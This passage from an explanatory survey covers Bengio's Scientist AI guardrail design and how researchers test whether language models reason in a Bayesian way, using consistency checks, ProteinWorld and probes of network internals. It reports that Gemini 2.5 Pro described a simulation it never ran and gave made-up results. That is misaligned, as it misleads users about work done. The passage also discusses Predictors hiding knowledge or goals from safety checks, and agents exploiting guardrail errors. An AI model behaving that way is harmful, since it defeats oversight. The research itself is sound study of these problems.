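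The posterior has to include a correct model of the world among its hypotheses. To meet this requirement, the paper allows hypotheses of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code, with a prior that favours shorter ones. This is close to Solomonoff's prior, but a real network can't cover all those hypotheses, so the correct model may still be missing.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with the design and leaves its validation to future work. The design requires training the Predictor from scratch, since a pretrained language model has already learned from unlabelled claims, but the paper suggests that fine-tuning such a model could provide early evidence. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a Predictor as large as the leading models would cost billions.

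### Objections to the design

A network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting at it eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements, and that the probabilities of those statements determine the answer. An explanation that merely sounds good should therefore cause inconsistencies that training penalizes. They concede that knowledge without a verbal form could remain hidden, as could a goal that affects only the safety-critical answers. They argue that such a Predictor would be rare, but this argument again depends on C and R. Checks on the network's internals might help, but the argument doesn't include them.

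The posterior might also favour a theory in which a manipulative agent produced the data. The paper answers that such a theory would predict the harm the agent causes, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This argument is convincing as long as the Predictor's answers about harm are close to the posterior.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 design, objects that a system without goals can still give dangerous answers. If asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the research. In the 2026 design, the guardrail should withhold this answer if the Predictor expects it to cause harm. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it makes safety depend on forecasts about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

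The post also argues that a system can't discover causes without acting. If people who take a supplement have fewer colds, the supplement may help, or healthier people may be more likely to buy it, and observing more buyers won't show which is true. A commenter answered that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right about the causes they describe. The post's author replied that a system limited to such knowledge would only index what people have already written. The objection is weaker against the 2026 paper, which allows code outside the Predictor to gather information under audited rules. The data also includes records of other people's experiments. But the Predictor can't learn by trying things and receiving rewards, and the post's author expects laboratories that allow such learning to stay ahead.

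Wiblin raised a related doubt, that companies would already be investing in the approach if it produced more capable systems. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Neither answer is evidence about how capable a Predictor would be.

Customers mostly want agents, and Bengio told Wiblin that the Predictor could become one. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then choose an action with a high probability. The 2026 theorem does not cover such an agent. An agent that compares thousands of actions will tend to pick those whose safety the Predictor overestimates, so small errors matter more than they do when people ask the questions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposes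 installing a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls would provide further protection.

### Which conclusions need the Bayesian target

The claim that training gives the Predictor no direct reason to influence the world requires only that nobody selects Predictors by the effects of their answers. It doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. A language model in pretraining already comes close to meeting this requirement, since it learns to predict a fixed collection of text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that developers have a better chance of getting a model to pursue prediction than most other goals, because prediction is a simple objective. This argument also applies to predictors without a Bayesian target.

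But a system can be indifferent to outcomes and still be unsafe. A Predictor that answers 0% to every question, including those about harm, meets the formal definition of consequence-invariance. As a guardrail for an agent, it would approve every action. Bengio and colleagues separate claims from facts because, they say, a language model trained only on fixed text may still imitate the people who wrote it. This separation is a way of labelling data and needs no particular rule of inference. The Bayesian target matters when the Predictor has to assess whether an unverified claim is true, because it defines a correct answer where nobody can supply one. In the supplement example that answer was 14%, though a different prior would have given another figure.

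The proof of Theorem 5.26 never uses Bayes' rule. It would work for any training penalty and any definition of danger, as long as C and R had the same meaning. In the wider argument, the posterior is both the target that training should approach and the measure of harm. Another target could replace it if a guardrail based on that target were safe.

The 2024 bound does depend on Bayes' rule, because the rule limits how far the true theory's posterior can fall. A network that only approximates the posterior loses this guarantee. If it gave the cracked-flywheel theory a probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, the guardrail would drop that theory and its estimate of the danger would fall from 30% to 2%, so the agent could restart the machine.

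## Testing a system's stated beliefs

The guardrail in the last example failed because its network gave one theory a probability of 0.5% instead of 5%. Finding that mistake requires comparing the answer with the system's other answers or with the correct posterior, because 0.5% could have been right. Researchers make these comparisons with four tests, without looking inside the system. They compare answers to related questions, reorder the evidence, check whether the system's current probability differs from the average it predicts it will give after seeing more evidence, and measure the distance from a reference posterior.

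### Answers to related questions

A tester can look for a Dutch book in a system's answers by treating the stated probabilities as ticket prices, as in the betting argument. If the system gives event j the probability q_j and buys s_j tickets on it (a negative number means that it sells), its gain when the outcome is θ is

$$\Pi(\theta) = \sum_j s_j\big(1_j(\theta) - q_j\big)$$

where 1_j(θ) is 1 if event j happens and 0 if it doesn't. The answers are incoherent if some choice of the numbers s_j makes the gain negative for every θ.

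Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used this to test forecasts by three language models. They took questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and wrote variants with a known logical relation to the originals. Some of their examples come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- It gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that China would not. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects 1.23 and pays out 1.
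- It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%.
- It gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures".

The study had ten sets of questions for each kind of error. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, most models broke each rule in more than half of the sets. When they asked related questions in the same conversation, Gemini's failures fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, failed in only one of 30 sets. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules but have no shared set of beliefs across conversations.

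The conclusion is reasonable, though the high failure rates are partly due to the scoring. The researchers counted every discrepancy as a failure, however small, and ran the models with some randomness. A forecaster whose answers varied by a point or two would fail constantly without being badly wrong. A few of the pairs also lack the intended logical relation. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still have the job on 1 January. If he resigned, neither would happen, so the two probabilities could correctly add up to less than 100%. The low failure rates within a conversation should also be treated with some caution, because a model that can read its earlier answer of 35% only has to subtract it from 100%.

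Consistency checks are useful for forecasts because they can find errors before the outcome is known. Nobody can score a forecast of the 2028 presidential election until 2028, but Gemini's answers of 50% for a Democratic win and 55% for any other result are already inconsistent, because they add up to 105%. However, a system that answers 50% to every question would pass all three of these checks and be useless. It would violate the axioms only if someone asked it about three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, since three answers of 50% add up to 150%. The checks also don't measure calibration. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning would pass them even in a town where it rarely rains.

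### The order of the evidence

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its order carries no information, as with tosses of the same coin. A Bayesian who knows this makes the same prediction whatever order the observations come in:

$$p(\text{next} \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(\text{next} \mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every reordering σ. To run the test, an experimenter shuffles the examples in a prompt and asks again.

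A system might start at 50% for heads and, after each toss, move a fifth of the way towards the result. Heads takes it to 60%, and tails then takes it to 48%. If the same two tosses come in the opposite order, it goes to 40% and then to 52%. This system fails the test because it gives too much weight to recent tosses. The same behaviour could be sensible for a coin whose bias drifts over time, so the test applies only when the experimenter knows that order is irrelevant. The test also can't detect a system that ignores the evidence, because ignored evidence has no effect in any order.

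### Expecting to change one's mind

A reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow, and has no reason to doubt tomorrow's judgment, should be more confident today. For a Bayesian, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's:

$$p_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{n+1} \mid z_1,\dots,z_n\,\big]$$

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its current value. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a reasoner with a uniform prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of 8/12. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The expected value of the updated probability is (8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 8/12, which equals the current probability.

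Another system gives 70% to whichever side is ahead, or 50% if they are level. After one head, it gives heads a 70% chance. Another head would leave that figure at 70%, and a tail would return it to 50%. Weighted by the system's own probabilities, the expected figure after the next toss is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%, which is 64%, not its current 70%. Shuffling the tosses wouldn't reveal this inconsistency, because the system only counts them. The system that overweights recent tosses fails the order test but passes this one. When it gives heads 60%, its expected figure after the next toss is 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 48%, which is also 60%.

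In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use the example of a headache drug trial to explain why the property matters. A company has results from 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to simulate the other 50 repeatedly, to help it decide whether to continue the trial. The simulated patients contain no new information about the drug, so if the model's average prediction changes after it generates them, it has changed its forecast without evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

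The researchers tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on problems simple enough to have a known answer. In the coin problem, they gave a model 50 tosses of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and had it generate more. They checked whether the average result stayed the same along the generated sequence, and whether tosses near each other were related in the same way as tosses further apart. For comparison, they ran a Bayesian program through the same procedure and computed the range its results would fall within 95% of the time.

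Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within that range. The main exception was GPT-4, the most advanced model. Over 100 tosses, more models drifted outside it. The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. After 100 observations and 50 generated values, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a task in ordinary language, in which patients with a symptom had a 70% chance of a disease and patients without it had a 30% chance.

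The failures over long sequences are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has just a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so in 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues note this themselves, which is why they mostly used short sequences and removed outliers. The failures on short sequences of numbers are harder to explain this way. A different prior doesn't explain them well either, because after this many observations any reasonable priors lead to almost the same posterior.

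Falck and colleagues also measured whether the models became more certain at the Bayesian rate. If a model has learned a coin's bias only roughly, the share of heads should vary a lot from one simulated future to the next. With four times as many observations, and simulated futures four times as long, this spread should halve. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 the spread shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came close to the Bayesian rate.

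The paper claims to have falsified the hypothesis that language models learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way. It showed that these models, which answered without writing out any reasoning, don't perform exact Bayesian inference. This doesn't settle whether they come close enough to be useful, because with enough samples a statistical test can detect a departure too small to affect any decision.

### Bayesian on average

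*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) tries to reconcile these failures with the evidence that language models predict well. A transformer needs signals that mark each token's position to read text, where order matters, but these signals also let the order of coin tosses affect its predictions. The paper agrees that transformers violate the martingale property, and estimates that the violations shrink in proportion to (log n)/n as the number of examples n grows. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 would make them about 33 times smaller. The paper also claims that predictions are close to the best possible when averaged over all orderings of the examples.

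A user can take advantage of this by shuffling the examples, asking several times and averaging the answers. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% probability with one ordering and 80% with another. If the event happens, the log penalties are 0.74 and 0.32 bits, or 0.53 on average, while the averaged answer of 70% has a penalty of 0.51. If it doesn't happen, averaging helps more, with a penalty of 1.74 bits instead of 1.82. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged answer's penalty is never higher than the average penalty of the separate answers.

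A blog post, *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, calls the idea appealing but objects that the paper's formal argument doesn't establish it. The claim is therefore safer to treat as a hypothesis about how models behave. Even if it is right, it concerns an average over different orderings of the data, which hardly anyone computes. The drug company in Falck and colleagues' example would present its patients in one order and act on one answer.

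### Distance from a reference posterior

The remaining test measures the KL divergence D(p ‖ q) between a reference posterior p and the system's answer q. Suppose a measurement leaves two candidates for an unknown protein, with correct probabilities of 96.7% and 3.3%. A system that answers 64.3% and 35.7% favours the right candidate but has a divergence of 0.46 bits. One that splits its probability evenly has a divergence of 0.79 bits. This test therefore detects the error in the system that always answers 50%, and in every other system in the coin examples.

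| System | Heads and tails add to 1 | Ignores order | Martingale | Matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Moves a fifth of the way to the latest toss | yes | no | yes | no |
| 70% for the side that is ahead | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exact updating from a bad prior | yes | yes | yes | no |

The drawback is that someone has to know the correct posterior. This is possible for coins and for problems an experimenter has made up, but nobody knows the correct posterior for a blockade of Taiwan. In such cases, a system's stated beliefs can be checked only with the other tests and, eventually, against the outcomes.

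### Twenty Questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues used two tasks that need different kinds of reference. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can list exact probabilities for every animal, so the reference is calculated from the model's own smaller judgments. Suppose a model gives a penguin a 98% chance of fitting the answer "yes" to "Does it swim?" and a 99% chance of fitting "no" to "Does it fly?", and gives a duck 95% and 2%. Multiplying each animal's two figures and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the penguin 98% and the duck 2%. If the model then rates the penguin a 95% fit and the duck a 20% fit for both answers together, rescaling gives the penguin only 83%, which contradicts the model's separate judgments. The test checks only consistency, so a model with false but consistent beliefs about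 ducks would pass.

The other task, ProteinWorld, has an external reference. For each of five worlds, a program made up eight proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments, with fictional names so that a model could not rely on memory. Each protein was the right answer in one run, for a total of 40 runs. The prompt gave the prior and the full probability distributions, so a model had enough information to calculate the posterior after each experiment.

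The 96.7% above comes from a smaller world of this kind. An experiment measured one attribute as −1.47. For a protein called Xylocorein, the attribute follows a bell curve centered at −0.78, and the density at −1.47 is 0.354. For Nebulase the density is 0.012, and for the other two proteins it is practically zero. With equal priors, Xylocorein's posterior is 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% when it had to reply at once and 96.7% after writing out its reasoning.

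Without reasoning, all five models moved far from the reference within a few experiments. The newer ones often named the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than chance. The three models that supported reasoning did far better with it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their KL divergence was close to zero after any number of experiments. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld happened when a model made an arithmetic error or ran out of space before it finished. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

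In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and no formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and suggested a suitable method, simulating many random proteins and counting how often they fit the data. It had no way to run a program, but it described the simulation as if it had run it and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations that ruled out two of the four proteins. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples. The table gives its answers in one example and the KL divergences calculated from them.

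| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.6 bits | 7.1 bits | 0.001 bits |

The 7.1 bits would be infinite if Filbry and colleagues had not raised every zero probability to one in a million before comparing. They put the reference first in the formula so that it heavily penalizes ruling out a true hypothesis, because a scientist who does that causes more damage than one who is slow to drop a false one. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation, so making up results isn't a general habit of reasoning models.

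These results are strong, though Falck and colleagues seemed to have answered the same question in the negative two years earlier. Both findings can be right because they concern different abilities. Falck and colleagues tested what a model predicts straight after reading the data, while Filbry and colleagues also let models calculate. In the hard version, the model wrote a Python program that did the updating. ProteinWorld also supplies the prior and the likelihoods, which scientists usually have to argue about, so success there is evidence that a model can apply Bayes' rule to a given problem, but not that it would set up the right one.

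### What bad updates cost in choosing experiments

A scientist who can afford only a few experiments wants each one to be as informative as possible. The expected information gain of an experiment ξ is the amount by which it should reduce the entropy of the scientist's beliefs:

$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = H\big[p(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_y\, H\big[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big]$$

where θ is the hypothesis and y the result. The calculation uses the scientist's current beliefs, so a mistake in one update affects the choice of the next experiment.

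Suppose proteins A, B, C and D are equally probable. One test is positive for A and B only, and gives 1 bit of information on average. Another is positive for A only, and gives 0.81 bits. A system that has wrongly ruled out C and D calculates that the first test will give 0 bits and the second 1 bit, so it skips the test that could reveal its mistake. If the second test comes back negative, the system assigns B a probability of 1, although C and D are just as probable as B.

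To measure this shortfall, Filbry and colleagues compared each model with an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's in both tasks. Some of the weaker models almost never identified the animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemini matched it in the hard version when given Python.

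A model can lose points by choosing poor experiments or by drawing the wrong conclusions from good ones, and the 30-point gap combines both losses. Filbry and colleagues also ran the exact calculation on the evidence each model had gathered. Comparing its results with those of the program that chose its own experiments would show how much of the gap came from the models' choice of experiments.

The findings also bear on whether language models need outside software to manage their beliefs. A system called BED-LLM asks a model only for small judgments, such as whether a penguin swims, and uses ordinary code to update beliefs and choose questions. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with a prompt that asked reasoning models to do the whole procedure themselves. The prompt did about as well in Twenty Questions, and at some points better. This weakens one argument for the kind of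 Bayesian controller that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, which is that models can't update properly. But the same study found that models contradict themselves between conversations, which is partly why Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of a system's beliefs.

### Do stated probabilities drive actions?

A system could pass all four tests and then act on something other than the probabilities it states. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two kinds of failure. They ask a model for a probability and, in another conversation, for a decision with stated costs. The expected cost of the decision, above that of the best one, splits into two parts:

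$$R_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{L(a_q, p) - L(a^*, p)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(a, p) - L(a_q, p)}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here p is the correct probability, a* is the best action, a_q is the action that would be best if the stated probability q were correct, and a is the action the model chose. L is the expected loss.

Suppose the correct probability of a disease is 40%, and the loss is 3 for treating a healthy patient and 7 for failing to treat a sick one. Treating has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so treatment is better. If a model states 20%, the best decision given that probability is to withhold treatment, so its belief loss is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If it treats the patient anyway, the residual is −1 and the total is 0, even though its stated probability is wrong. If another model states 40% and withholds treatment, its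 belief loss is 0 and its residual is 1.

Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. They scaled the losses to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over nine pairs of costs. With at most one feature, several models that could reason before answering, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors that added to the loss. With three features, GPT-5.5 without reasoning had a total loss of 0.029, made up of a belief loss of 0.007 and a residual of 0.022. Reasoning removed the residual but hardly changed the belief loss, which fell to 0.005. With five features, belief loss was 0.015 without reasoning and 0.017 with it.

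Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 act consistently but didn't improve its beliefs, whereas it had greatly improved beliefs in ProteinWorld. This is probably because ProteinWorld's prompts describe how the data arise, and these prompts don't. In Sun and colleagues' data, the outcome depends only on how many features are present, not on which ones. A model that doesn't know this may use only past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. If two of the five features are present, there are about five such cases, compared with 50 that have the same number of features.

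To check this, the researchers recalculated the losses with the frequency among identical cases as the reference. GPT-5.5's total loss with reasoning and five features fell from 0.021 to about zero. The apparent error came from a different but fairly reasonable assumption about the problem. A KL divergence has the same weakness, since a reference posterior always includes the experimenter's prior, and a system may be far from that posterior only because nobody told it the prior.

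Sun and colleagues also worked out what each model's decisions implied about its beliefs. Each pair of costs sets a minimum probability at which treatment is worthwhile. If a model treats a patient whenever that minimum is 40% or lower, and never when it is 50% or higher, it acts as if the probability is between the two. With five features, GPT-5.5 with reasoning had a single switching point in every case, and its stated and implied probabilities were close. Qwen 3.6, a smaller model from Alibaba, had one in only 45% of cases without reasoning. In the rest, no single probability could explain its choices, so it makes little sense to ask whether its stated probability was sincere.

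A mismatch can have other causes. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for a decision, it chose correctly if it could reason first. Without reasoning, its choice matched the probability 87% to 90% of the time, so some of its residual came from difficulty applying the costs. Sun and colleagues also cite Yamin and colleagues, who found that models tend to use their own preferences instead of the costs a user specifies.

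### Training on the test

Sun and colleagues then used their measurements as rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B, another small model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning in four ways. The first rewarded accurate probabilities, using the formula 1 − (q − p)². The second rewarded good decisions. The third used the first reward for half of the examples and the second for the other half. In the fourth, the model stated a probability and then earned a second reward for a decision that fitted it. The table gives the results for forecasts of hail, where an expert-built Bayesian network supplied the correct probabilities. Negative numbers are improvements over the original model.

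| Reward | Belief loss | Total loss, decision in a new conversation | Total loss, decision after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Half and half | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then matching decision | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities made the stated probabilities much better, but the model mostly failed to use them when deciding unless they were in its context. Training on decisions produced the best decisions but barely improved the probabilities. This model lost most of its advantage when it had to state a probability first, presumably because it then acted on a number that training had barely corrected. Teaching the model to match its decisions to its stated probabilities worked only when it had just stated one. Similar effects appeared with clinical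 notes and with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Of the four methods, dividing the examples between the two rewards was the most reliable, because its gains held up in both formats. The gains in decisions also carried over to costs that were not in the training data. But the experiment warns that a good test result can mislead once developers have trained on the test. When they weren't asked for probabilities, two of the models made almost the same decisions as before training. A regulator who saw only the first column of the table would conclude that both of them, along with a third model, had learned to reason about hail.

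Rewarding coherence by itself would be worse. A model can make every pair of opposite answers add up to 1 by answering 50% each time, and it can satisfy the martingale property by never changing its probabilities. A developer who wants both coherence and accuracy must also reward the model for predicting what happens, or for matching known posteriors, as Bayesian teaching does.

The Scientist AI proposal faces this problem because its training has to remove inconsistencies between the Predictor's answers, which makes agreement between those answers weaker evidence that any of them are right. Testers could hold back some logical relations and formats from training, and compare the Predictor's answers with outcomes it has never seen. They would also need to test the actions of any agent that uses the Predictor, since better probabilities did not reliably lead to better decisions in Sun and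 colleagues' experiments.

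## Checking the computation inside a network

Testers can hold back questions and formats from training, but they still see only a small share of the cases that a system will meet later, and that share can be misleading. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained two transformers to follow a changing hidden state through sequences of 20 noisy observations. One was complete, and the other had no attention in its top two layers. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier parts of its input. On new sequences of 20, the entropy of the complete network's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.000075 bits on average, and the other network's by 0.0016 bits, so few tests would distinguish them. On sequences of 50, the errors were 0.029 bits and 1.8 bits, when the largest possible entropy was 2.3 bits.

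Both networks were almost exactly right on sequences of the length they had trained on, so their answers there couldn't show which one would keep following Bayes' rule on longer sequences. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for abstract reasoning, notes more generally that several rules can explain a set of examples perfectly, including some quite different from the rule that produced them.

### Process and output

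Lawrence and Maasch (2026) conclude in *What is AI reasoning?* that researchers should define reasoning by how a system reaches its answers, as "a process of exact rule application, not an output". In their definition, a reasoner has beliefs, evidence and a set of rules at every step. A step is valid if the new belief comes from applying one of those rules to the current beliefs and evidence. A valid step is also sound if everything it starts from is true by some outside check. In the factory example, a program that applies Bayes' rule to a false prior of 50% reasons validly but not soundly. A doctor who guesses the correct posterior of 9.2% has not reasoned by this definition.

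An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, uses the term "reasoning zombies" for systems whose output sounds like reasoning but which lack a valid internal process. It also requires a reasoner to execute its rules exactly every time, although a rule may call for approximation or a random choice.

Under this definition, a rule can be any function that turns the current state into a new belief, and a system may learn its own rules. The two-line program that prints 9.2% when the alarm sounds applies such a rule exactly, and arguably every neural network does too, because its weights define a function. Lawrence and Maasch let each researcher specify the rules, beliefs and evidence. Their definition can therefore help to check whether a system follows a rule named beforehand, such as Bayes' rule, but it excludes very little if no rule is named.

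Many developers would reply that following a rule just means behaving reliably. If two systems gave the same answer to every possible input, no user could ever be better off with one than with the other. This is hard to dispute, and it settles the matter for the two-line program, because anyone can try both of its possible inputs. But nobody can try every input to a large network, and the computation inside it is evidence about how it would behave on the untried ones. MIRI's argument about testing therefore applies even to someone who defines rule-following by behaviour. Lawrence and Maasch accept that good performance is enough for some purposes, but they ask for a valid process where conditions change, rare events matter, someone may attack the system, or mistakes have serious consequences.

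### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues call their experiments Bayesian wind tunnels because the experiments test networks under controlled conditions. In each task, the experimenter can calculate the posterior exactly, and there are far too many possible hypotheses for a network to memorize.

In one task, a random code matches each of 20 symbols with a different partner. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes. The network sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict the partner of the next symbol. After 12 pairs, eight partners are left, each with a probability of 1/8, so the entropy is 3 bits. After 16 pairs, four are left and the entropy is 2 bits. On codes it had never seen, a transformer with 2.7 million weights came within 0.003 bits of the correct entropy on average.

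Correct entropy alone is weak evidence, because a network that gave 1/8 to each of eight impossible partners would also have an entropy of 3 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured the KL divergence, and found 0.0008 nats for new symbols in this task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden-state task. For the hidden-state task they also report a total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, of 0.018. That is larger than a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats allows, so either one figure is wrong or the two cover different cases. By either figure, the network is close to the posterior.

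They then compared four kinds of network of broadly similar size: the transformer, the LSTM, Mamba and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba is a newer design that carries a compressed state forward and has no attention. An MLP is a plain network that takes in the whole sequence at once. In a third task, which tested recall, the network saw 16 pairs of symbols and later had to give the partner of one symbol.

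| Network | Secret code, error in bits | Hidden state, error in bits | Recall, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | no better than chance |

Only the MLP failed at all three tasks. Attention isn't essential for this kind of inference, since Mamba tracked the hidden state better than the transformer did. That ranking is uncertain, though, because the transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the transformer in the earlier experiment, which was almost the same size but adjusted to the task.

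Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the transformer that had learned the code task. Its first layer gives each symbol its own direction in the network's internal space, nearly at right angles to the others. In later layers, attention narrows to the symbols that are still possible. Near the output, the internal values lie along a curve ordered by the posterior's uncertainty. Removing any one of the six layers increased the error more than tenfold.

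These findings fit a process of elimination, which is all the code task requires. The prior is uniform and every likelihood is either 0 or proportional to the same constant, so applying Bayes' rule just means crossing off the partners already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest. A network could learn to do this without being able to weigh evidence of different strengths. The LSTM, for example, was nearly perfect on the code but no better than the MLP on the hidden state.

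The hidden-state task requires weighing evidence, so success there means more. But the complete transformer's error grew almost 400-fold between 20 and 50 observations. Because the error grew smoothly, with no jump just after 20, Agarwal and colleagues infer that the network repeats the same updating step at each position. That is plausible, but the repeated step must be slightly inexact, and an inexact application of Bayes' rule is invalid by Lawrence and Maasch's standard.

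### The shape of a belief

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the internal structure of a network before examining it. They used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each move. Their simplest example repeats a 0, a 1 and then a random 0 or 1, as in 011010011. An observer who starts in the middle doesn't know which of the three positions comes next, so they give each a probability of 1/3.

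If the observer sees 01, a random digit must come next. After 10, the next position is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the position are different. If the next digit is 0, the digit after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network trained only to predict the next digit will therefore make better predictions later in the sequence if it distinguishes the two beliefs.

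Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for equal thirds. After 01 the observer is at a corner, and after 10 halfway along an edge. In other processes, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on one of these and looked for the fractal with a linear probe,

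$$b \approx Wa + c$$

where a is the list of 64 numbers in the network's last layer, b is the list of three correct probabilities, and W and c are whatever values give the smallest squared error. When they plotted the probe's estimates, the fractal appeared. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not simply imposed the shape.

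In that process, however, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so the fractal might reflect only the network's predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, in which two random digits come before a third that depends on whether they differ. Here many different beliefs give the same prediction. The distances between points inside the network matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than the distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). The shape appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

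A probe can recover any information that a simple formula can extract from the network's numbers, even if the network never uses it. Shai and colleagues write that they did not test whether their networks update the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Failing to find the shape would not settle the question either, because a transformer with hand-written weights solves the second process perfectly without storing beliefs in this linear form.

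In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on a process with three hidden states used a simpler method. It attended mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights almost exactly matched a formula that adds up contributions from the last eight. The formula contains no belief about the hidden state. But if older symbols hardly matter, the last eight nearly determine the correct belief, so a probe might find a belief in a network that only applies the formula.

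### Changing the belief

A better test is to change the supposed belief and see whether the predictions change with it, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with the flight-recommending models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this on six open language models, the largest with 9 billion weights. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

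The researchers then overwrote the belief at the last ten letters with a different one. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions moved towards those that fit the new belief and away from those that fit the letters in the prompt. Inserting an unrelated belief did not cause this shift, so it didn't come from disturbing the network in general.

This is good evidence that the models use at least part of what the probe finds, but it is unclear which part. A belief determines the prediction for the next letter, so overwriting the belief also overwrites that prediction. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. Although they picked processes that the models predict well, in the four main examples the strongest model was only about as accurate as a predictor that remembers the last 4 to 11 letters. The probes could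 also recover beliefs fairly well from letters without long-range patterns, so a high R² overstates how much of the history a model tracks.

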